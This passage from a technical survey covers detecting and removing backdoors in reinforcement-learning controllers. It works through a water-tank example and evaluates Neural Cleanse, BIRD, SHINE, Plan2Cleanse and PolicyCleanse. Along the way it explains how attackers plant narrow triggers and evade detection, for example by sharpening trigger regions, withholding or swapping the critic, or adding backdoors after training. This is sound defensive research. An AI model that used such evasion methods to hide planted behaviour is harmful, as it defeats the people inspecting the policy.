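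Boxes also cannot represent every trigger exactly. Li and colleagues' backdoor activates when three of the five scaled inputs lie in intervals of width 0.1 and the other two lie between 0.9 and 1, with one smaller than the other. A box can express the intervals but not the ordering of the last two inputs. As with the traffic triggers, the defender has to choose suitable variables before searching.

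### Measuring size across different sensors

The sum of changes to raw sensor readings depends on the units. Suppose the tank's standard deviations are 0.1 meters for level, 3 liters per second for inflow and 2 degrees for temperature. Moving an average state to the center of the trigger region changes the inflow by 3 liters per second and the temperature by 4 degrees, for a total of 7. Lowering the level by 1.83 standard deviations looks much smaller than that if level is measured in meters (0.183) and much larger if it is measured in millimeters (183).

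The CartPole triggers from Ma and colleagues show the same problem. One overwrites a velocity with 100, and another overwrites an angle with −0.42. In raw units, the velocity value is about 240 times larger in magnitude, though each trigger falsifies only one reading.

Dividing each change by the reading's standard deviation in clean rollouts removes the units. Unlike dividing by the range, this works even when a sensor has no formal limits. When a reading barely varies, however, dividing by its tiny standard deviation makes even a small change look very large. A reasonable fix is to set a minimum divisor, such as the smallest difference the sensor can register.

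Scaling alone ignores relations between sensors. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for them:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here μ is the mean clean observation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the readings vary and move together. If a tank's level and inflow have a correlation of 0.9, raising both by one standard deviation gives a distance of only 1.03, because they usually rise together. Raising one and lowering the other gives 4.47, although the sizes of the scaled changes add up to 2 in both cases.

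The formula suits data that form one compact cloud. If a valve is nearly always fully open or fully shut, the mean position is half open, so the distance is smallest at a position the valve rarely takes. Wang and colleagues replaced vehicle positions with the gaps between vehicles before applying the formula, because mixtures of plausible gaps and speeds remain plausible.

Counting the changed sensors is simpler, and it fits an attacker who has to break into each sensor separately. It is of little use for an attacker who drives a car, because one tap on the brakes changes several sensor readings in the car behind.

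None of these measures identifies the tank's backdoor. If the defender overwrites the level with −1.83, the normal formula gives −0.232 + 0.1z₂, which is 0 or less in the 99% of states where the inflow z₂ is below 2.32. The table compares the candidates by their change from the average state, in standard deviations.

| Candidate | States with the outlet shut | Readings changed | Sum of changes | Mahalanobis distance |
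|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite level with −1.83 | 99%, without the backdoor | 1 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Overwrite inflow with −1 and temperature with 2 | 100%, through the backdoor | 2 | 3.00 | 2.24 |
| Add −1 to inflow and 2 to temperature | 17%, almost all without the backdoor | 2 | 3.00 | 2.24 |

A test that prefers the smallest successful change selects the level instead of the trigger. Measuring to the nearest corner of the trigger region, inflow −0.9 and temperature 1.9, doesn't help, because the temperature change alone exceeds 1.83. Comparing the minimum change needed for each target action also fails. The level is supposed to control the valve, and overwriting it with +1.83 fully opens the outlet in 99% of states, so "open" and "shut" require the same minimum change whether or not the policy has a backdoor.

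Physical limits also help, by excluding states that cannot occur. Wang and colleagues required their triggers to have speeds within the range that traffic reaches and enough distance between cars to fit the vehicle in front. A defender can apply the same limits, often most easily by searching over variables that cannot conflict. For a pendulum, searching over the angle and then computing its sine and cosine keeps the two readings consistent.

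These limits suit a search for triggers that an attacker creates physically. They would exclude the out-of-range values used in many published attacks, so a defender who also worries about falsified sensor readings needs a separate search without the limits.

Image searches often also penalize scattered changes. *BIRD*, for example, adds up the squared differences between neighboring entries of the perturbation, since patches tend to be compact. Sensor readings usually have no natural order. If the tank's readings are listed as level, inflow, temperature, the perturbation (0, −1, 2) has a penalty of 1 + 9 = 10. If inflow is listed first, the same physical change becomes (−1, 0, 2), with a penalty of 1 + 4 = 5. A smoothness penalty makes sense when the order has a meaning, as with laser distances measured at successive angles around a robot.

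### Why gradients can miss a narrow region

A gradient-based search uses the slope of the action with respect to each reading to move towards the target action. Outside the tank's trigger region, the slope is 0.4 for level, 0.1 for inflow and exactly 0 for temperature. A search for a shut valve will therefore lower the level, leave the temperature alone and move steadily towards the false trigger. In the 22% of states where the outlet is already fully open or fully shut, all three slopes are 0.

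A trained network has softer edges than this formula, but the gradient can still fade quickly. Suppose the backdoor switches on along a logistic curve with a width parameter of 0.02 standard deviations. At 0.4 standard deviations from the edge, the slope is less than a hundred-millionth of its peak, so the optimizer would need to start almost inside the region for the slope to guide its search.

Attackers can preserve normal performance by sharpening the edges of the trigger region. Li and colleagues added 2,000 mispriced examples to 200,000 correct ones, which raised the network's squared error on clean data from 0.0307 to 0.0399. When they surrounded the mispriced examples with 8,000 correctly priced ones, the error fell to 0.0315, and the backdoor still worked on 96.5% of triggered inputs. Confining the backdoor this way presumably also removes much of the slope that a search would follow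 to find it.

Li and colleagues' own search shows how hard such a region is to hit. The backdoor occupied about five millionths of the volume of the scaled input space. They started gradient ascent from the 21,000 training examples with the largest errors and reached 15,847 distinct local maxima. Only four were inside the backdoor region, and another two were in the shell of correct examples around it. All six had errors in roughly the top 1.5%, a group of about 240 maxima. They stood out from the rest of that group because an unusual number of training examples lay nearby, but the buyer of a policy rarely has its training data. Li and colleagues warn that without that data, finding a highly localized backdoor may require a very dense set of starting points and a lot of computation.

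The usual remedy is to restart from many random points. If these follow the tank's ordinary distribution and the gradient is useless outside the region, it takes about 5,700 restarts to have a 95% chance that at least one begins inside it. Spreading the starting points evenly between −3 and 3 on both readings reduces this to 2,700. If the gradient is also useful within 0.2 of the region's edges, about 300 are enough. Gradients then save much of the work, but only because the restarts have already covered the space.

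Smoothing replaces the action at a point with its average over random nearby points, which spreads the backdoor's effect over a larger area but also weakens it. With noise of one standard deviation around the tank's mean state, the backdoor lowers the average valve opening by only 0.0002. Even reducing the random error to that size would take about 2.2 million samples. Smoothing is more useful for refining a candidate that is already close, or for getting past small irregularities in the network.

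Gradient-free methods try inputs, keep the ones that score well and concentrate later trials around them. They don't need the controller's weights, and they can handle saturated actions or a score that comes from a simulator. They still need differences in score to guide the search. If every point outside the trigger region scores the same, they choose points at random until one lands inside it.

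### A plain sweep as the baseline

An alternative is to vary one reading at a time. Trying 100 values for each of the tank's four readings takes 400 queries. This would find any trigger on a single reading that is wide enough to include one of the tested values. It would find the tank's actual trigger only if the inflow happened to be in range while the temperature was being varied.

The inflow is in the trigger's range about 5% of the time, and in most of those cases the level is high enough for a shut valve to stand out. Repeating the temperature sweep over 72 random clean observations, which takes 7,200 queries, therefore gives a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor at least once. Sweeping all six pairs of the four readings takes 60,000 queries but doesn't rely on chance.

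A sweep also shows whether the opening changes gradually or abruptly. As the level changes from one grid value to the next, the opening changes by at most 0.024. With the level one standard deviation above its mean and the inflow at −1, the opening stays at 0.8 as the temperature rises, then drops to 0 when the temperature enters the trigger region. This jump distinguishes the backdoor from the ordinary effect of the level, which the size of the change in opening did not. A jump doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, because some correct policies also switch abruptly, such as a good MountainCar policy that reverses its push when the car changes direction.

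The number of queries grows quickly with the number of readings swept together. Bipedal Walker has 24 readings, which form 276 pairs. Sweeping every pair at 100 values per reading takes 2.76 million queries. For a policy with two hidden layers of 64 units, that is around 16 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Sweeping every set of three readings takes about 2 billion queries.

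A coarser grid may be enough. If the trigger is at least 0.2 standard deviations wide on each reading, 31 evenly spaced values between −3 and 3 will hit it. Testing every pair of readings then takes 265,000 queries, and testing every triple takes 60 million. If the trigger is ten times narrower, testing every triple takes about 55 billion.

Trigger inversion is therefore worth using over a sweep only if it can find triggers that a sweep can't feasibly search for, which are those that involve many readings, very narrow ranges or a sequence of observations. This comparison changes if the vendor limits queries or each query needs a physical machine.

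### Scoring candidates by rollouts

A sweep records what the policy does in one time step, while a rollout shows what happens afterwards. Suppose the water rises by a millimeter a second while the outlet is shut. After ten seconds the accumulated penalty is 0.055, which is less than the normal penalty for being a few centimeters off target. After 600 seconds it is 180, compared with about 30 for a normal rollout.

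Rollouts also help with the false trigger, provided the defender distinguishes a falsified reading from a real state. *BIRD* does this in its tests by changing only the policy's observations for a sensor attack and changing the physical state when the trigger is another agent's action.

If a rollout starts with the tank level really low, the policy correctly shuts the outlet and the level recovers. If it starts with a normal level but with the real inflow and temperature set to the trigger's values, the backdoored policy shuts the outlet unnecessarily and the level climbs. Both candidates looked harmful when the readings were falsified, but only the backdoor trigger is harmful when the tank is really in that state. This test applies only to triggers that can physically occur, so it cannot rule out a backdoor when the candidate requires a false reading.

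The simulator can also show whether an attacker could produce the trigger. Some attackers need to control only part of it. Li and colleagues describe one who waits for the market to bring all but one of the inputs into range, then uses fake bids to move the last, implied volatility. Someone who controls the tank's inflow could similarly wait for a warm day. A defender who only watches normal rollouts might wait a long time for the same coincidence, so it is better to start the simulator in the suspected state.

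Noisy returns increase the number of rollouts needed to test a candidate trigger. If returns have a standard deviation of 10, detecting a drop of 5 takes about 63 rollouts with the candidate and 63 without it, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection. A drop of 150 is obvious from one rollout. Testing thousands of candidates requires a stricter threshold, because a 5% rate would produce about 50 false alarms for every 1,000 harmless candidates. Using the same random disturbances with and without the candidate can reduce the noise considerably.

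The search also takes a lot of simulator time. Running a single 600-step rollout for each of Bipedal Walker's 2.76 million pair settings would take 1.7 billion steps, or 46 hours at 10,000 simulated steps per second. Using 63 rollouts per setting would take four months.

A faster approach is to screen candidates by their immediate effect on the action and simulate only the most suspicious ones. At the same speed, 1,000 candidates with 63 rollouts each would take about an hour. Screening would miss sequential triggers, so the search for those has to run in the simulator. *Plan2Cleanse* does this with a tree search guided by falling reward, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can still miss rare triggers.

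## Experiments with access to the policy network and its critic

A defender who has the policy's weights can run Neural Cleanse almost unchanged if the policy has a small set of actions. Each action takes the place of a class, and observations from rollouts replace the labeled images. Several studies have tried this, mostly on video games. A defender who also has the critic can instead search for inputs whose value the critic overestimates.

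### Neural Cleanse with actions as classes

Kiourti and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their own backdoored Breakout policies, which take images as input and choose among four actions. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel square in the top left corner. In their targeted attack, the square made the policy take one particular action at least 99% of the time. Neural Cleanse returned a patch close to the planted one. Judging by eye rather than with an outlier test, they concluded that a defender who looked at the patch would arguably claim to have found the trigger.

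Neural Cleanse failed to find the planted trigger in the untargeted version of the attack. In this version, whenever the square appears during training, the attacker replaces the policy's action with a random one and rewards it regardless of which action it is. The trained policy then spreads its choices over several actions when the square is present. Neural Cleanse returned a different patch for each of the four actions.

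The objective explains this failure. If the triggered policy takes each of the four actions 25% of the time, the true trigger falls short of the 99% that Neural Cleanse requires for a target action, and its cross-entropy loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, whichever action is the target. The optimizer therefore moves away from the true trigger and towards any pattern that produces one action consistently.

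The untargeted backdoor was just as harmful. With the trigger constantly on screen, the Breakout policy lost a life after 20 steps on average, compared with 24 and 26 for two targeted versions and 723 for a clean policy. An objective that rewards any change in the action would at least not rule out this trigger.

The outlier test is also fragile when there are only four actions. Suppose the search returns masks of 9, 80, 100 and 130 pixels, and the 9-pixel mask belongs to the planted trigger. Its anomaly index is 2.2, just above the threshold of 2. If the other three masks had been 70, 100 and 140 pixels, the index would have been 1.5 and the policy would have passed, even though the planted trigger's mask was still 9 pixels.

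In *BIRD*, Chen and colleagues used Neural Cleanse as a baseline in six settings and reported poor detection scores in all of them. Four of the six are Atari games with the untargeted attack, on which Kiourti and colleagues had already reported a failure. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the method handles a backdoor with one target action.

In *SHINE*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) provide a better test because their main Atari experiments use the targeted attack. They compared Neural Cleanse with their defense, which looks for triggers in recordings of failed rollouts. They scored each recovered trigger's fidelity to the planted one, with 1 meaning a perfect match. They then retrained the policies with the recovered triggers and tested them in an environment where the planted trigger sometimes appeared. The StarCraft rows show win rates for teams trained with the QMIX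 and COMA algorithms, which share one fidelity score.

| Task | Fidelity of Neural Cleanse trigger | Score before treatment | Retrained with that trigger | Retrained without a recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.268 | −0.010 | −0.102 | 0.032 |
| Breakout | 0.296 | 16.40 | 11.50 | 20.37 |
| Space Invaders | 0.217 | 108.3 | 293.7 | 639.0 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 0.045 | 19.6% | 23.8% | 82.6% |
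| StarCraft, COMA | 0.045 | 62.0% | 21.9% | 88.9% |

In three of the five cases, the policy did worse after treatment with the Neural Cleanse trigger than with no treatment. In all five, ordinary retraining in the same environment worked better than using the trigger.

A fidelity of 0.296 on Breakout seems to contradict the close match that Kiourti and colleagues saw. The two studies may have obtained different patches, but a pixel-by-pixel score is also much stricter than visual comparison. If a recovered patch covers 3 of the 9 planted pixels and 10 others nearby, its precision is 3/13, its recall is 3/9, and the combined F1 score is 0.27.

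High fidelity did not guarantee a successful repair either. The feature-based method of Wang, Mei and colleagues, also built for classifiers, reached fidelities between 0.896 and 0.962 on the same tasks. But retraining the Breakout agent with the method's trigger gave a score of 15.36, below the untreated agent's 16.40.

In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues report similar results for Neural Cleanse. A backdoored Breakout policy scored 16.25 under attack before treatment and 6.45 after it. Without the trigger, its score fell from 22.93 to 8.22. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the retraining itself, which trained the policy to respond to a patch that had little to do with the backdoor. On Pong, the clean score fell less, from 1.000 to 0.867, but the treatment did nothing against the trigger.

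*PolicyGuard* uses Neural Cleanse as a baseline in another way. The baseline compares the network's neuron activations on each new observation with those that the recovered trigger produces, and flags the observation if they are similar. This avoids the damage from retraining but still requires a useful recovered trigger.

The results from Kiourti, Yuan and both groups led by Chen all come from policies with discrete actions. Yuan and colleagues did not use Neural Cleanse in their three simulated robot contests because it does not apply to continuous actions. Kiourti and colleagues had already written in 2019 that backdoors in controllers with continuous outputs would need entirely new defenses.

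### Why *BIRD* searches for a higher value

*BIRD* replaces the target action with the critic's estimate. It searches for a change to the observation that makes the critic predict a higher return, although the backdoor lowers the actual return.

The attacker trains the tank policy to shut the outlet when the trigger is present by giving it a false reward for doing so, and the critic learns from the same rewards. Suppose the policy is normally five centimeters off target, which gives a reward of −0.05 per step, and the discount factor is 0.99. The critic's normal estimate is then −5. If the attacker gives a reward of +1 per step for ten steps whenever the trigger appears, the estimate at the start of those ten steps is about +5. The false reward is given only in training, and the real tank's level rises while the outlet is shut.

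A clean policy's critic has not been trained on false rewards, so Chen and colleagues expect the same search to find a change that either improves the policy's real performance or makes little difference. The resulting test finds the input change to which the critic assigns the highest value, then runs the policy with that change and measures the real return.

The attacker's reward scheme affects the strength of the critic's signal. In the strongest targeted attack by Kiourti and colleagues, the attacker forces the target action in half of the triggered training steps, with a reward of +1, and forces other actions in the remaining half, with a reward of −1. The false rewards deliberately average zero, because an action stands out more if the triggered state doesn't look valuable in general. A critic that estimates only the value of states may therefore show almost no rise, but one that estimates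 the value of state-action pairs should still rate the target action highly. *BIRD* accepts either kind of critic, but its main Atari results are for the untargeted attack, which rewards every triggered action and so raises both kinds of estimate.

### How the search works

In its simplest form, the search solves

$$\max_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,Q\big(s+\Delta,\ \pi(s+\Delta)\big)\,\big]$$

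Here, s is a state that the policy visits in clean rollouts, Δ is the change to the observation, and Q is the critic's estimate of the return after a given action in a given state. The policy and the critic both receive the changed observation. If only a state-value critic is available, V(s + Δ) replaces Q.

Many changes could raise this estimate, so *BIRD* adds two separately weighted penalties, the L1 norm of Δ and the smoothness penalty on neighboring entries.

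*BIRD* does not adjust Δ directly. It draws each entry from a probability distribution and adjusts the distribution, which Chen and colleagues say gives a more stable and less noisy result. They first scale observations to lie between 0 and 1, so no entry can change by more than 1 in either direction. For entry i, the method draws a number pᵢ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution with parameters α and α + eᵢ, then sets

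$$\Delta_i = 2p_i - 1, \qquad \text{with the final estimate}\quad \Delta_i = \frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha + e_i} - 1$$

The value of α stays fixed and the search adjusts only eᵢ. With α = 1, for example, eᵢ = 0 means no change on average, eᵢ = 2 lowers the reading by half its range, and eᵢ = −2/3 raises it by half its range. A small neural network computes the values of eᵢ from the current state, which allows the change to differ between states. (The paper's formula applies the penalties to p instead of Δ. Taken literally, the size penalty would push every reading to its minimum, so this is presumably a slip in notation.)

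The search trains this small network with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. It draws perturbations, scores each one with the critic and the penalties, and adjusts the network to make high-scoring perturbations more likely. The suspect policy and the critic stay fixed.

Chen and colleagues deliberately avoid using the critic's gradient, which REINFORCE doesn't need. A search that followed this gradient could find a meaningless input that gets a misleading score from the critic without changing the policy's action. Random sampling makes such inputs harder to find, but the search still rewards them because the score is still the critic's estimate for the altered observation.

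Sampling also rarely hits a narrow trigger region. Suppose the tank's readings are scaled so that three standard deviations either side of the mean cover the range from 0 to 1. With α = 1, the search starts by drawing each change uniformly between −1 and 1. The trigger region is 0.2 standard deviations wide on two readings, so about one draw in 3,600 lands inside it. That is practical, since each draw needs only a pass through two networks. A region of the same width on three readings would take about 216,000 draws per hit, and one on four readings about 13 million. Until it hits the region, the search learns from draws that raise the critic's estimate for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

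### The detection score

Once it has a candidate, *BIRD* runs the policy several times with and without the change and computes

$$\varphi = \frac{\text{average return with the candidate} - \text{average return without it}}{\eta_{\max}}$$

where the candidate is present at every step. It calls the policy backdoored if φ is −0.9 or lower. A perturbation that leaves the return alone scores about 0, and one that helps scores above 0.

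The score depends heavily on η_max, which the main paper defines only as the environment's maximum reward difference. The planted triggers' effects give a rough idea of its value. The table uses the averages that Chen and colleagues report with and without the planted trigger, and its last column gives the largest η_max for which the drop between them would bring the score to −0.9.

| Setting | Without trigger | With planted trigger | Share lost | Largest η_max that works |
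|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 8.0 | 97% | 322 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 19 | 97% | 657 |
| Qbert | 13,488 | 150 | 99% | 14,820 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 146 | 92% | 1,748 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 74.4% | 6.5% | 91% | 75.4 points |
| StarCraft, COMA | 93.0% | 1.3% | 99% | 101.9 points |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% | 16.5% | 69% | 40.3 points |
| Sumo | 28.9% | 11.2% | 61% | 19.7 points |
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 49.7% | 22.5% | 55% | 30.2 points |

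A natural scale for a win rate would be 100 percentage points. The planted trigger in You Shall Not Pass would then have a φ of −0.36, far from the threshold. Even a perturbation that made the robot lose every game would only reach −0.53, because the robot wins just over half its games without any perturbation. Of the five settings scored by win rate, only COMA would meet the threshold.

Dividing by the policy's own normal score would work for the first six settings but still fail for the three robot contests. *BIRD* did flag backdoored policies in You Shall Not Pass, so it must have used a smaller η_max there or measured something other than wins, such as per-step reward. Anyone who picks η_max after seeing how much a known backdoor lowers performance is using information that a buyer doesn't have.

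The threshold also depends on having a good policy. Chen and colleagues say that all their policies were close to optimal in the clean environment, and they recommend a more conservative threshold for weaker ones. A mediocre policy has less return to lose, so even a severe backdoor may not reach −0.9.

If the reward doesn't measure a harm, φ can't reflect it. Yu and colleagues criticize earlier defenses for this limitation, because rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active.

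### Detection results

For each of the nine settings in the table, Chen and colleagues trained five backdoored and five clean policies. They scored the detector with F1, which combines the share of backdoors found with the share of alarms that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of backdoored policies the detector flags, FP is the number of clean policies it flags, and FN is the number of backdoored policies it misses. A score of 1 means the detector made no mistakes.

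In three settings, they kept the recovered triggers and replaced φ with trigger size (the number of changed entries). This shows how much the scoring contributes by itself.

| Setting | F1 with φ | F1 with trigger size | What the φ result means in policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 0.909 | 0.571 | All 5 backdoors found, 1 false alarm |
| StarCraft, COMA | 1.000 | 0.347 | All 5 found, no false alarms |
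| You Shall Not Pass | 0.667 | 0.263 | 3 found with 1 false alarm, 4 with 3, or 5 with 5 |

The first two rows favor φ. The third is much weaker than it looks, because a detector that flags all ten policies without examining them also has an F1 score of 10/15, or 0.667. Finding three backdoors with one false alarm would be more useful than flagging everything, but would have the same F1 score.

Chen and colleagues say that they carefully tuned the threshold for the trigger-size column and report the best result. But a threshold generous enough to flag every policy scores 0.667, so the best threshold must score at least that, and all three reported values are lower. Two of them, 0.347 and 0.263, are also impossible to obtain from a single pass over five backdoored and five clean policies, so they may be averages over repeated runs. The comparison therefore probably understates how well trigger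 size could do, although the COMA and Qbert scores for φ are still clearly better than 0.667.

Five policies per group is a small sample. At the usual 95% level, detecting five out of five is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 55%, and zero false alarms out of five is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 45%. Someone screening hundreds of downloaded controllers, most of them clean, would need a much tighter bound on false alarms.

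A further experiment varied the attack on Space Invaders. The default trigger was a 3-by-3 square that appeared in 10% of training states.

| Trigger | F1 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.0 | No mistakes |
| Circle | 0.909 | 1 false alarm |
| Triangle | 1.0 | No mistakes |
| 5 by 5 square | 0.833 | 2 false alarms |
| 7 by 7 square | 0.889 | 1 backdoor missed |
| In 20% of states | 1.0 | No mistakes |
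| In 40% of states | 0.889 | 1 backdoor missed |

*BIRD* still performs reasonably well, and larger triggers do not defeat it the way they defeat a test based on trigger size. The number of false alarms varied, even though Chen and colleagues used the same five clean policies in every row and the shape of a trigger planted in another policy can't affect a clean one. All five passed in the default test, but one failed in the circle test and two failed in the 5-by-5 test. The search or the test rollouts probably gave different results on different runs. A defender should therefore repeat the whole procedure before accusing anyone, and treat a single φ below −0.9 as a reason to look further.

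### Removing the backdoor

The repair step gives some indirect evidence about how closely *BIRD*'s recovered triggers match the planted ones. Chen and colleagues first tried retraining the policy, with true rewards, in an environment that contains the recovered trigger. The policy became robust to the recovered trigger, but the planted one often still worked.

They then compared which neurons the two triggers activated. The most strongly activated neurons overlapped a lot, even when the triggers looked different. Their final method therefore feeds the policy the recovered trigger, finds the 10 to 30 neurons with the highest activations, and sets their weights to zero. They choose the exact number for each policy based on how it performs early in retraining. They then retrain the whole network with the recovered trigger present part of the time, while limiting how far the policy's action probabilities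 on clean states can move from their original values.

Without the neuron reset, the repaired COMA team won 6.7% of its games when the planted trigger appeared, compared with 1.3% before repair. With the reset, it won 90.7%. For You Shall Not Pass, the figures were 29.5% without the reset and 46.7% with it. So a policy can become immune to the recovered trigger but remain almost completely vulnerable to the planted one. This is a good reason not to build an input filter or approve a repair using only the recovered trigger. A defender without access to the planted trigger would have no direct way to notice the failure.

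The full method worked well across the nine settings. On Breakout, it raised the average score under attack from 8.0 to 269, compared with 298 for the untreated policy in clean play. Fine-tuning in a clean environment, the obvious simple remedy, reached only 10.6. The full method somewhat reduced performance in clean play, where the average Space Invaders score fell from 610 to 529 and the win rate in four-legged Run to Goal fell from 49.7% to 44.2%.

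Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who anticipates the reset and keeps the network's weights small, so that no small group of neurons dominates. *BIRD* still raised the Space Invaders score under attack from 170 to 512. Another countermeasure, a trigger that changes shape and position, was difficult to plant, and the untargeted version reduced the score only from 580 to 510. Yuan and colleagues had the same trouble on Pong, where a moving trigger cut the score by 30.3% in a targeted attack and 1.2% in an untargeted one. These failures concern image patches, but the traffic backdoors show that an attacker can plant a trigger region in speeds and distances.

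Other groups have run *BIRD* on their own backdoored policies. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues report that treatment raised the Breakout score under attack from 16.25 to 19.90 and the Pong score from 0.033 to 0.960. The Breakout score in clean play fell from 22.93 to 19.90. The treated policies' scores are identical with and without the trigger, including their standard deviations. Separate measurements would normally differ slightly, so the table may show one measurement twice, in which case it gives results for only one of the two conditions.

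### When the critic is missing or honest

*BIRD* depends on a critic that learned from the attacker's false rewards. A seller can leave out the critic or supply one from a clean policy to hide the backdoor. Chen and colleagues recognize both possibilities.

A defender who receives no critic can train one by running the policy in a clean simulator and recording its returns. But the trigger rarely or never appears in those rollouts, so the new critic has little or no data from which to learn the trigger's value. A search using that critic would find only ordinary states that it rates highly. Checking a supplied critic against real returns doesn't reveal a swap, because an honest critic and a poisoned one should both predict clean returns correctly.

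Some attacks do not poison the critic. The malicious simulator of Rathbun and colleagues does not change the rewards, so the critic learns no bonus for the trigger. Adding a backdoor to a finished policy also requires no false rewards during training, and *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) reports that a backdoor of this kind evaded *BIRD*.

In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues describe the attack used in the robot contests as training one network to imitate a mixture of winning play and quick failure. Imitation doesn't need rewards, so it wouldn't by itself produce a critic that overvalues the trigger. This might explain why *BIRD* did worst on You Shall Not Pass among the four settings where exact scores are available.

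When the critic is missing or may be unreliable, the defender can still use the other half of *BIRD*, which measures φ. This requires only the policy, a simulator and a candidate trigger, which can come from a sweep or any other search.

### What carries over to sensor readings

The three robot contests are the experiments in *BIRD* closest to a physical controller, since their policies receive state vectors and produce continuous actions. They show that the search can run on such policies without a list of target actions. But the trigger in these contests is an opponent's behavior at the start of a game, and they do not test a replacement trigger on one sensor or one defined by a narrow range of ordinary readings.

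Several details need changing. The Beta distribution requires a lower and an upper limit for each reading. If the defender takes these from clean rollouts, the search can't reach a cart position of −4.8. Wider limits solve this but make narrow regions harder to find. For the reasons given earlier, the size penalty needs scaled readings, and the defender usually has to drop the smoothness penalty. Resetting 10 to 30 neurons is also a much bigger intervention in a small controller. In a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, it would erase 8% to 23% of the hidden units.

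Letting the perturbation vary with the state causes a more serious problem, because the search can then replace a reading completely. The replacement that a clean critic values most highly may be one that indicates perfect performance. For the tank, this is a level reading stuck at exactly two meters. The critic predicts an excellent return because its input shows the level on target, but the policy stops responding to the real level, which drifts.

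If the water rises by half a millimeter per second, it is 30 centimeters too high after ten minutes. The accumulated penalty is about 90, compared with 30 for a normal rollout. The candidate therefore lowers the return by 60, even though the policy has no backdoor. The expectation in *BIRD* that a clean policy will do no worse under the perturbation recovered for it does not hold here. That expectation is much safer for a small patch in the corner of a game screen, because the patch can't make the whole game look won.

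A planted trigger that keeps the outlet shut for the full ten minutes would lower the return by 150. With a threshold of −0.9, φ flags the backdoored policy and clears the clean one only if η_max is between about 67 and 167; a smaller value flags both. If the tank is four meters tall, the level can be at most two meters off target, so the largest possible difference over 600 steps is 1,200. Using this maximum reward difference as η_max gives φ = −0.125 for the backdoored policy, so neither policy is flagged.

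The tank's rewards also make a poisoned critic harder to recognize. In Atari games, most steps earn nothing, so a false reward of 1 at every triggered step stands out in the critic's estimates even though it is within the normal range of rewards. A controller penalized for its error already earns close to the maximum of 0. An attacker who stays within the normal range, as Kiourti and colleagues require of a stealthy attack, can add only about 0.05 per step. Ten triggered steps would then raise the critic's estimate from −5 to −4.5 instead of to +5. The attacker can still teach the backdoor by heavily penalizing every other action.

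A defender can learn more from the critic by comparing its prediction with a simulated rollout that starts in the suspected state. If the tank really is at two meters, the critic predicts a good return and the rollout confirms it, which rules out the stuck-level candidate. If the inflow and temperature really are in the trigger region, the critic predicts −4.5 or better, but the rollout, with the outlet shut throughout, gives a discounted return of about −10. This gap reveals the backdoor even though the false rewards were small. The check works only for states that the simulator can produce. Critics also make errors unrelated to backdoors in states they have rarely encountered, so a gap of this size would mean little without a comparison with other rare states.

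## Experiments that search by running the controller in simulation

A defender who has neither the weights nor the critic can still run the policy in a simulator and look for conditions that make it fail. *PolicyCleanse* and *Plan2Cleanse* do this for backdoors that another agent activates through its behavior. Both control that agent and search for moves that lower the suspect policy's return.

### Training an opponent to set off the backdoor

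In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo and colleagues train a new policy to play against the suspect one, whose weights stay fixed. Each training episode starts with a performing phase, in which the new policy acts for 40 steps with four-legged robots ("ants") or 10 steps with two-legged ones ("humanoids"). In the observing phase that follows, its robot stands still for 50 steps while the suspect policy keeps playing, which gives the damage time to appear. Detection improved with longer waits and was best at 50 steps.

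The opponent's training maximizes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} -\gamma^{t} R_t \;+\; \gamma^{N} B$$

where Rₜ is the suspect policy's reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. B is a final payment of +1,000 if the suspect policy fails during the observing phase and −1,000 if it doesn't.

For ants, failure means an unusually low total reward. Guo and colleagues run the suspect policy 500 times against an opponent that does nothing and record the negative of its total reward each time. They set the threshold at an anomaly index of 4. If the median of these values is 20 and the median absolute deviation is 5, the threshold is about 50. For humanoids, failure means the suspect robot falls over.

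A motionless opponent is a risky reference. In the original attack by Wang, Javed and colleagues, the trigger is an opponent standing still, so all 500 reference runs would contain it. The reference totals would already be bad, which would raise the threshold and could hide the backdoor. Guo and colleagues planted random trigger actions instead, so their experiments should mostly avoid this problem. A defender who doesn't know the trigger should also collect reference runs against an opponent that plays normally.

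Each training run uses one random seed, which fixes the starting situation. Since a trigger that works from one start may fail from another, Guo and colleagues repeat the search with many seeds. They call the policy backdoored if the search succeeds with any seed.

### Success rates across seeds

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each combination of robot and game. Each observation had 122 numbers for ant robots and 380 or 395 for humanoids. The performing phase involved 320 joint commands for an ant and 170 for a humanoid, far too many for a grid sweep.

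Within 2,000 training iterations, the search found a working trigger on at least 11.6% of seeds for ant agents and 36.6% for humanoid agents. It found none in the clean agents. After 2,500 iterations, with results combined over many seeds, it classified every agent correctly.

The number of seeds a defender needs depends on the backdoor. If each seed has an 11.6% chance of success, the defender needs 25 independent seeds for a 95% chance of at least one success. At 36.6%, the defender needs seven. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues found that three seeds were enough to detect every backdoor, and that a single seed detected about 80% in three of the games. The lower rates probably come from weaker backdoors that make the victim act randomly or stand still. The search found these less often than backdoors that make the victim fail quickly.

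A run of 2,500 iterations took about six hours on one graphics card. If every seed needs its own run, 25 seeds would take about six days on that card, though the runs can go in parallel.

Flagging a policy after any success also makes a false alarm more likely as the number of seeds grows. If a clean policy had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each seed, 500 independent seeds would give it a 39% chance of being flagged. Finding no false alarms among 50 clean agents is good evidence of a low false-alarm rate, but the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% per agent.

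### Differences between the clean and backdoored agents

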